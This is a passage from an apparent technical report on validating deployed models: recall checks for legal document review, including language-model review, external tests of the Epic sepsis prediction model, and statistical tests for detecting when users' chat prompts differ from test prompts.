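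According to the order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the figure isn't decisive. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely repeated what the opponent already had. The same rules applied if people had read every document without TAR, and 2,500 documents were then sampled from those they had rejected. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia later used very similar wording in an order in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020).

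The check in the Broiler Chicken order covers only documents that remain after keyword searches and other filters. If a keyword search kept 75% of the relevant documents and the software found 90% of those, true recall would be about 68%, but the check would show 90%. Sampling only the documents that pass the filters is the same mistake as sampling the insurer's index without its folder of rejected files. Lawyers may not notice how much their keywords miss. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, in which experienced lawyers believed their searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found about 20%.

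### Tests of language models

A language model can follow written instructions on what counts as relevant, so it doesn't need thousands of labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, which describes itself as the first study of this approach in a live legal matter, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the sort of review protocol that lawyers already write for human reviewers.

More recently, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, tested Relativity's language-model product, aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a client's past matter. Measured against human reviewers' decisions, its recall was 89% and its precision 85%. Its results were more mixed when identifying the particular legal issues in a document.

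In 2026, the law firm Redgrave ran a larger test on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's blog, that a document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal requirements to be relevant, and that merely mentioning opioids was not enough. The test compared a review using aiR with one using conventional TAR and a team of 24 people. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the results of either review, and judged 73 of them relevant.

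| | aiR | Conventional TAR with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 88% (78% to 94%) | 64% (52% to 75%) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The conventional review missed more than a third of the relevant documents, yet these figures imply an elusion rate of 26/880 (about 2.95%), just under the 3% limit in the Cerebras protocol.

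The conventional team's own check was even more misleading. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the team sampled the documents it had set aside and reported a recall of 100%. The software had passed about 97% of the relevant documents to the reviewers, who rejected about a third of those. The team's check missed these rejections, which the second sample in the Broiler Chicken order is designed to find. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* also recommends sampling all three groups, because an elusion test alone can overestimate recall.

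### Disagreement over what is relevant

The reviewers in the Redgrave test may not have been careless. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data and concludes that the two recall figures aren't comparable. A document counted as found by the conventional review only if both the software and a human reviewer selected it, while aiR's selections needed no human agreement. With the reviewers' decisions applied to both systems, recall was 64% for the conventional software and 59.5% for aiR. Without them, it was 97.2% and 88%.

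That second comparison favours the conventional software, which reached 97.2% by selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman accept that reviewing so many would probably be unreasonably expensive. They also tested an older machine-learning method of their own, trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions, and found it about as effective as aiR. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, but the comparison under equal conditions seems a fair correction to the headline figures.

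The expert and the reviewers disagreed about what was relevant. Cormack and Grossman measured their agreement by dividing the number of documents that both marked relevant by the number that at least one did. The result was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. In earlier studies, the figure was between 0.16 and 0.35 for different professional reviewers, and between 0.60 and 0.81 for one expert who judged the same documents twice.

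Human review has always been an imperfect standard for judging software. Grossman and Cormack (2011) presented evidence that TAR could give better results than having people read every document. Ahmadia and colleagues cite that article's finding that human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. They also cite a more recent study in which recall was about 55% for human reviewers and 96% for a language-model system.

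One response is to let the expert reconsider. In the Redgrave test, the expert used aiR's explanations to review 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and aiR had called relevant. He changed his mind on ten. Cameron points out that nobody knows whether he did so because the explanations were right or only because they were persuasive. The expert didn't re-examine any documents that he alone had marked relevant, so the exercise could raise aiR's score but not lower it. Counting the ten as relevant would raise aiR's recall from 88% to 89%.

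Ahmadia and colleagues recommend rechecking every disagreement after the blind labelling and logging all changes. This would remove the bias towards one kind of error, though a fluent explanation could still sway the expert. Cameron suggests adding a second, independent expert, which would help with that.

Disagreement matters less when the aim is to compare two systems. Cormack and Grossman argue that an independent reviewer's labels, though fallible, can support such a comparison if both systems perform the same task. When opponents disagree, a court can let both sides see the decisions. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a court did this in June 2025, when Uber wanted social media posts from people suing it over sexual assaults. Uber could inspect samples of the posts, learn which ones the plaintiffs' lawyers had called relevant, and negotiate over the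 rest.

### When relevant documents are rare

Lawyers often use a sample of about 385 documents to get a 95% interval with a margin of 5 points. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that estimating recall with that precision requires 385 relevant documents. If 10% of the collection is relevant, a random sample would need about 3,850 documents to contain that many, and at 2%, about 19,250. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) states the general rule that the required sample size is inversely proportional to the share of relevant documents.

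Ahmadia and colleagues also work through a collection of 500,000 documents. An early sample suggests that 10,000 of them are relevant. The software marks 8,500 documents. A sample of 1,500 from the rest contains ten relevant ones, which implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%. But the interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%, and is probably too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate of 10,000.

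Practitioners mainly reply that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, so a wide interval may be acceptable. In ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, a sample of 1,078 rejected documents contains three relevant ones, and recall is between 83% and 99%. The article describes this as more than adequate to defend the review, which is reasonable because even the lower end is above the 70% to 80% in the Broiler Chicken order, though a range that starts at 41% would be harder to defend.

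### Validation of language models in current cases

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend two checks when a language model does the review. The lawyers first refine their instructions on a small, varied set of documents. They then run the model on a random sample from the collection, typically about 1,000 documents, and estimate recall, precision and elusion before paying to process the rest. If they use a control set, the person writing the instructions should not see its contents. After the review, the lawyers check another random sample of the final output, including any changes made by people and any documents that arrived during the review.

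An opposing party may never see the results of the sampling. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, LinkedIn filtered its files with 25 search strings and then used aiR to make the final decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking. According to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the judge refused because they had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444, and had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's work.

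The court called aiR "a form of technology-assisted review" (DLA Piper, 2026) and so applied existing rules. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) likewise reports that the court required no special approval or heightened scrutiny for a language model.

This is difficult for the plaintiffs because the withheld figures are the ones most likely to reveal a deficiency. Two days later, in *FTC v. Uber*, a court in the same district ordered a party to hand over a sample of irrelevant documents from its TAR training set. DISCO, a legal software company, attributes the difference to a specific challenge to the tool's results and the lack of agreed disclosure terms. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* also suggests that the outcome in *Schulte* may depend on an agreed protocol. A party that wants validation figures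 would do well to negotiate for them at the start, as the parties in *Cerebras* did. Their agreement also covers logs of the instructions given to the model.

### Why each case needs its own check

A good result in one case is weak evidence of how the same software will perform in the next. Every new lawsuit brings a concept shift, in the sense used earlier, because what counts as relevant depends on the lawsuit. For example, an email about sales targets may be central to an antitrust case but irrelevant to a patent case.

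The share of relevant documents also changes, which can alter precision as it did with the credit notes. In the two tests Keeling described, aiR had almost the same recall, 89% and 88%, but its precision was 85% in the first and 29% in the second. Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the small share of relevant documents, about 7%. The small share can't be the whole explanation, because Cormack and Grossman cite 2009 TAR results with precision of 67% to 88% on topics where at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant. The difficulty of the legal question and the choice of expert probably matter as well.

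Cormack and Grossman add that opioid litigation has received so much press coverage that results from it may not apply to an obscure dispute. The 45,004 documents were not a random sample of their parent collection of 1.4 million, so the measured recall might not hold for the rest of that collection either.

Ahmadia and colleagues advise testing again if the instructions change, the developer updates the model, or the document population changes substantially. A new lawsuit normally brings new instructions and documents, and the developer may have updated the model by then.

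## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until it is well under way. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, developed a model to warn doctors of sepsis sooner. It may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Epic built the first version, released in 2018, from the records of three health organisations, and hundreds of hospitals then ran it on their own patients.

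### Scores, alerts and the AUC

The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes, using laboratory results, medication and other entries in the record. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alerts in two county emergency departments in Houston. A pop-up warning interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more.

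Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of alerts that are correct.

All three depend on the threshold, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 4, 9 and 30, and four without it score 1, 3, 5 and 12. They form 12 pairs, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 9 of them, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert, at every possible threshold. At a threshold of 6, this model would alert for two of the three patients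 with sepsis and one of the four without.

### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

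At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model alerted in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis that the model identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

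Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 hospital encounters. The pooled AUC was 0.65, and its 95% interval (0.61 to 0.70) lies entirely below Epic's range. Two of the studies used overlapping records from Michigan, so they are not fully independent. But the third covered nine other hospitals, and none of them had an AUC above 0.72.

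Not all of Epic's other models fell short by this much. The model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate had a pooled AUC of 0.79, close to Epic's figure of 0.80. The model that predicts death within about a year had a pooled AUC of 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

### What counted as sepsis

Epic and the University of Michigan used somewhat different definitions of sepsis. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used criteria close to those of two federal health agencies. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but thought Epic's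 definition was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

A change in the definition of sepsis is a concept shift, because the same patient can have sepsis under one definition and not under another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured the effect on a later version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They kept the patients and scores the same and changed only the definition. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use, and 0.94 under a definition based on federal rules for hospital quality. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the three definitions.

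The definition of sepsis alone made a difference of 0.09 in AUC, which is large compared with the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Dutta and colleagues also cite a study that tested the first version at another hospital, defined sepsis by diagnosis codes as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.83. The definition therefore probably explains a good part of the original gap, though that hospital's patients also differed from Michigan's.

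### Predictions made after clinicians had acted

A sepsis alert is much less useful once a doctor has started treatment. The first version of the Epic model included antibiotics among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. To see how much this mattered, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's performance three times, using only predictions made before a cut-off that they moved earlier each time.

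| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance at the earliest cut-off. Doctors' orders don't explain all of the drop in its performance, because early predictions are harder to make and use less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 between the same two cut-offs, so perhaps two-fifths of its drop came from relying on what clinicians were already doing.

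Alerts also often came late at the Houston hospitals. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic responded to the Kamran study by saying that several organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One such study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider this study prone to bias because it identified cases from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. An alert could still help by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already have, but that is a different benefit from predicting sepsis early.

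### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition throughout and set the threshold in each system to catch 60% of cases.

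| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better in every system than the first version, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, which is in the middle of the new results, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to the average but a poor guide to any one hospital. Wong and colleagues also compared the model with clinicians' first orders for antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test, and the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

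Most alerts were still false. The figures above count each patient only once, but staff see repeated alerts for the same patient. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, hospitals had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared per-patient and per-prediction results at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 of the model had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each true one was 6 per patient and 24 per prediction. They argue that counting per patient makes the model look better than it is, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and so have less time to trigger a false alert. Muting repeat alerts for eight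 hours, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can mute a later correct one.

### Sicker patients and missing blood tests

Michigan and Oregon, the two systems where version 2 ranked patients least accurately, run only large specialist hospitals, which treat more complicated cases. Sepsis is harder to distinguish when many patients already have failing organs or abnormal test results. Sepsis also began later in patients' stays at these two systems. In Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory.

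The first version showed the same pattern. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes the nine-hospital study that Patel and colleagues included. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. In the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, hardly better than chance.

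Performance differences within Mass General Brigham are better evidence that patient mix matters, because its hospitals share one record system and one tuned model. The model's AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Hospitals also differ in what they record and how quickly. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore those scores. As a result, Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory, so faster lab results might improve Michigan's sensitivity more than a better model would.

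Hospitals also differ in how they code sepsis for billing. A hospital that uses the code more readily will seem to have more cases, and a model trained on those codes partly learns how the hospital bills.

### False alerts where sepsis is rare

Label shift makes a model's alerts less reliable where sepsis is rarer, as it did with the credit notes in the invoice example. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at every hospital. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients include 100 with sepsis, of whom 80 trigger an alert. Of the 900 without sepsis, 90 trigger a false alert. The PPV is therefore 80/170, or 47%.

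In a hospital where 2% have sepsis, 1,000 patients include only 20 cases, and 16 of them trigger an alert. The other 980 patients produce 98 false alerts, so the PPV is 16/114, or 14%. In general, where π is the share of patients with the condition,

PPV = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The AUC is the same in both hospitals, so a buyer who compares only AUCs won't notice the difference. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four systems, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

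Changes of this size occur between testing and use. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that uses chest X-rays. Deterioration followed 20.3% of the examinations in its test set, but 10.1% when the hospital ran the model on live data in May and June 2020. With the sensitivity and specificity above, that change would lower the PPV from 67% to 47%.

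Hospitals seldom show label shift alone, because those with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients in general. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have raised the model's PPV at Michigan. With MetroHealth's specificity, that PPV would have been about 39%, but it was 13% because so many Michigan patients without sepsis also had high scores.

### Tuning on a hospital's own records

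To tune version 2, a hospital first matches each input the model expects with the corresponding entry in its own records. It then labels past patients by the Sepsis-3 definition and retrains the model on them, keeping the design and list of inputs set by Epic. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000.

It is still unclear how much tuning improves the Epic sepsis model's performance. All four systems in the Wong study had tuned the model, so there was no untuned version to compare. The untuned model had an AUC of 0.86 at the three hospitals in the Tuttle study, while the tuned model had an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, in the same region. That small difference could just as easily be due to differences between the patients.

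Each hospital must still choose its own threshold. The threshold for detecting 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, even after tuning. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alerts but missed more than the intended 40% of cases.

### Silent running

In silent running, a hospital runs the model on live patients but hides the output from the clinicians treating them. This makes the later comparison fairer because Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics, and a visible alert can prompt the orders that make it look correct.

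Mass General Brigham tested its tuned model this way before deciding whether to use it. Its staff trained the model on patients from early 2023, then froze it. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Afterwards, the researchers used database queries to find who had developed sepsis and when, and read 35 randomly chosen records to check that the queries worked. They compared each patient's highest score before sepsis with the outcome, tried a range of thresholds, and checked whether accuracy changed from week to week.

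The test covered 198,494 encounters. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity and specificity best, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It would have alerted in 21% of encounters, and 11% of those alerts would have been correct. At every threshold, at most half of the alerts would have been correct.

A warning of 3.4 hours may also be less useful than it sounds, because the 3.4 hours end when a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that point.

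A silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto exposed a fault that ordinary testing had missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the silent trial, which covered 523 new kidneys from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as blocked.

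The team found that the new patients were younger and that more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, which had changed from JPEG in the original images to PNG in the new ones. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

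The researchers retrained the model on the old and new images together, then tested it on fresh data in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. The model was working again, but it would still have flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

Silent running can't show whether clinicians would respond to the alerts or patients would benefit. It is also difficult once staff rely on an earlier version. The four systems in the Wong study couldn't silence both versions at once, so they switched their alerts to version 2 and kept version 1 running in the background. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, reports that methods for silent trials still vary widely and cites another review that found no formal guidance for them.

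### Hospitals with few cases

Patel and colleagues advise every hospital to run these models silently at first and to budget for thorough local validation. A small hospital could fairly object that it has no data scientists and sees little sepsis. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a category of small, mostly rural hospitals, together had 11,215 encounters and 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need nearly three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for tuning.

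Validation needs far less data than tuning. For those two hospitals together, the AUC was 0.89, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.92, narrow enough to rule out a failure like the first version's. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 102 cases would have an interval of about 72% to 87%. The AUC is also encouraging for other small hospitals, since it equals the AUC for the whole group. The nine-hospital study likewise suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

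A shared testing service could supply the missing staff. A university or regional group would write the definitions and database queries once, and each hospital would run them on its own records and send back only the totals. The hospitals in the Wong study similarly used common definitions, ran separate analyses and exchanged no patient data. Someone at each hospital would still have to check that the queries find the right entries, because an outsider won't know, for example, that one ward records blood pressure in a different field.

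Pooling the hospitals' results as well as the work would provide more cases, but it could hide the model's failure at a particular hospital. In the study of the first version, AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. It would be safer to pool only hospitals with similar patients and to report each hospital's figures beside the average, even if the confidence intervals are wide.

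A hospital can check for false alerts on its own. If it reads the charts of 200 randomly chosen patients who would have triggered an alert and finds 23 with sepsis, the PPV is between about 8% and 17%. Missed cases are much harder to count because they are rare among patients below the alert threshold. At Mass General Brigham, fewer than 1% of these patients developed sepsis, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 of their charts to find ten missed cases. A small hospital would therefore gain most from outside help measuring sensitivity, or from methods that need no labels (see "Estimating accuracy on an operator's data without labels").

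## Detecting that users' prompts differ from test prompts

A company that runs a chat model may never learn which of the model's answers were wrong, whereas a hospital can eventually find out which patients had sepsis. But the company can compare its users' prompts with the developer's test prompts without labelling either collection. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The test assumes that both collections are random draws from the same source, and rejects that assumption if they differ by more than chance would explain.

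Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. The developer tested the assistant on 1,000 prompts, and the pharmacy draws another 1,000 at random from its first month of use. A program sorts both collections by topic. (All figures for the pharmacy are invented.)

### Checking one feature at a time

| Topic | Share of test prompts | Share of users' prompts | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
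| Orders and delivery | 50% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Products | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Prescriptions | 19% | 32% | 0.07 |
| Taking medicines together | 1% | 3% | 0.02 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.14 |

The last column adds up to the population stability index (PSI). If q_k is a topic's share of the test prompts and p_k its share of the users' prompts, then

PSI = Σ (p_k − q_k) ln(p_k / q_k)

For prescriptions, that is 0.13 × ln(0.32/0.19), or about 0.07. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

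The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking. A bank has to wait about a year to see how many borrowers default, so in the meantime it checks whether its applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build its model. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), the usual rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. By this rule, the pharmacy's PSI of 0.14 is a small change.

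These thresholds ignore sample size. With K groups and samples of n and m prompts from the same source, the PSI averages about (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For two samples of 100 prompts in ten groups, that is 0.18, so the rule would usually report a change when nothing had changed. For the pharmacy's samples, the average is 0.006. The operator can find a safer threshold by repeatedly drawing random samples with the test set's shares, calculating the PSI each time, and using the value that only 5% of the simulated PSIs exceed.

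The PSI is infinite if a group is missing from one collection, as handwritten invoices were from the developer's test set. Merging small groups avoids this but can hide the new group. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap as an alternative that is easier to explain. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. The pharmacy's overlap is 35 + 30 + 19 + 1, or 85%.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual choice for comparing a numeric feature, such as prompt length, between test prompts and users' prompts. It finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of test prompts but only 45% of users' prompts have at most 20 words, the gap at 20 words is 15 percentage points. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that vendors of commercial monitoring tools for language models have settled on this test and the population stability index (PSI).

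Both methods examine one feature at a time, so they miss changes in how features combine. The test set might contain questions about orders in English and about prescriptions in Spanish, while real users do the reverse. If the totals for each topic and language stay the same, neither method detects the change. Both methods also cover only the features that someone thought to record, a weakness they share with operational profiles.

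### Training a classifier to tell the collections apart

A classifier can detect differences that nobody listed in advance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The operator labels each prompt by collection, shuffles the prompts, trains a classifier on one part to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the collections come from the same source, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy should be close to 50%.

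With 1,000 held-out prompts, the accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of √(1/4,000), or 1.6 percentage points. An alarm that goes off when accuracy exceeds about 52.6% therefore has a 5% false-alarm rate.

Even if a classifier can tell users' prompts from test prompts with an accuracy only slightly above 50%, the change can be large. Suppose 10% of users' prompts are of a kind absent from the test set, and the rest are like the test prompts. Even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time, because it would have to guess on the familiar prompts. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 1,000 held-out prompts would detect the difference about 94% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy were 55%, but only about 35% of the time if it were 52%.

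The test misses differences that are too rare or too subtle for the classifier to learn. Training on more prompts helps the classifier learn them but leaves fewer for measuring its accuracy. The test can also flag a trivial difference. If the pharmacy's log adds a time stamp to every message, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy without learning anything about what customers want.

The classifier's advantage is that it gives every prompt a probability of coming from real use, so the operator can read the prompts with the highest probabilities and see how they differ from the test prompts.

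### Maximum mean discrepancy and MAUVE

The other two methods first turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of prompts within each collection with the similarity between collections. A common measure of similarity for two embeddings x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

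MMD² = (average similarity within the first collection) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between them)

If the averages are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.10. To check whether chance alone could explain this value, the operator pools the prompts, randomly splits them into two new collections, and recalculates MMD². After 1,000 shuffles, the operator raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

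MMD can detect changes in combinations of features, but it misses whatever the embedding leaves out. The questions "Can I take two of these?" and "Can I take ten of these?" may have nearly the same embedding, though they need very different answers. An MMD value is also hard to interpret, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of prompts.

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure for comparing machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two collections of text. It clusters the embeddings from both collections together and calculates each cluster's share of each collection. The result is two lists of shares, p and q, like the columns in the pharmacy's table. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p|q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), measures how far one list is from the other. The PSI is the sum of the divergences in both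 directions, KL(p|q) + KL(q|p), so it becomes infinite when a group is missing from one collection.

MAUVE avoids this by comparing each list with a mixture of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, which includes every cluster found in either. For a scaling constant c, the pairs exp(−c·KL(q|r)) and exp(−c·KL(p|r)) trace a curve as λ goes from 0 to 1. MAUVE is the area under that curve, which is 1 if the two lists are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap.

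MAUVE has no standard alarm threshold. As a baseline, an operator can split one collection of prompts at random and calculate the MAUVE score between the two parts, then see how far the score between test prompts and users' prompts falls below it. MAUVE misses changes within a cluster. If questions about children's doses and adults' doses share a cluster, a switch from one to the other won't change the score.

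### "Failing Loudly" and later comparisons

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many of these tests on two standard collections of small images. They altered the collections in ten ways, such as adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing most examples of one class, and counted how often each test detected the change.

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
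|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on an image classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell the collections apart | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method was to separately test each of the ten class probabilities from an existing image classifier. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that these simple tests did as well as MMD, even with a strict correction for running several at once. The choice of features seems to have mattered more than the choice of test. A chat model has no short list of class probabilities, so its operator has to rely on embeddings or on topics chosen by hand.

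Changes that affected only some of the images were much harder to detect. When the researchers altered every image, the best method detected the change 64% of the time with 100 images. When they altered one image in ten, it detected the change only 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% with 1,000.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced these detection rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then tried the methods on 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, after adding a column of artificial labels and changing some of them. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests flagged every batch, altered or not, because columns resembling ID numbers differ between almost any two stretches of the table. In the scenarios that changed 5% to 10% of the labels, a faster approximation of MMD flagged an average of 80% of the altered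 batches and 3% of the others. It was unreliable when fewer than 0.6% of the labels changed.

### Prompts from other months, users and places

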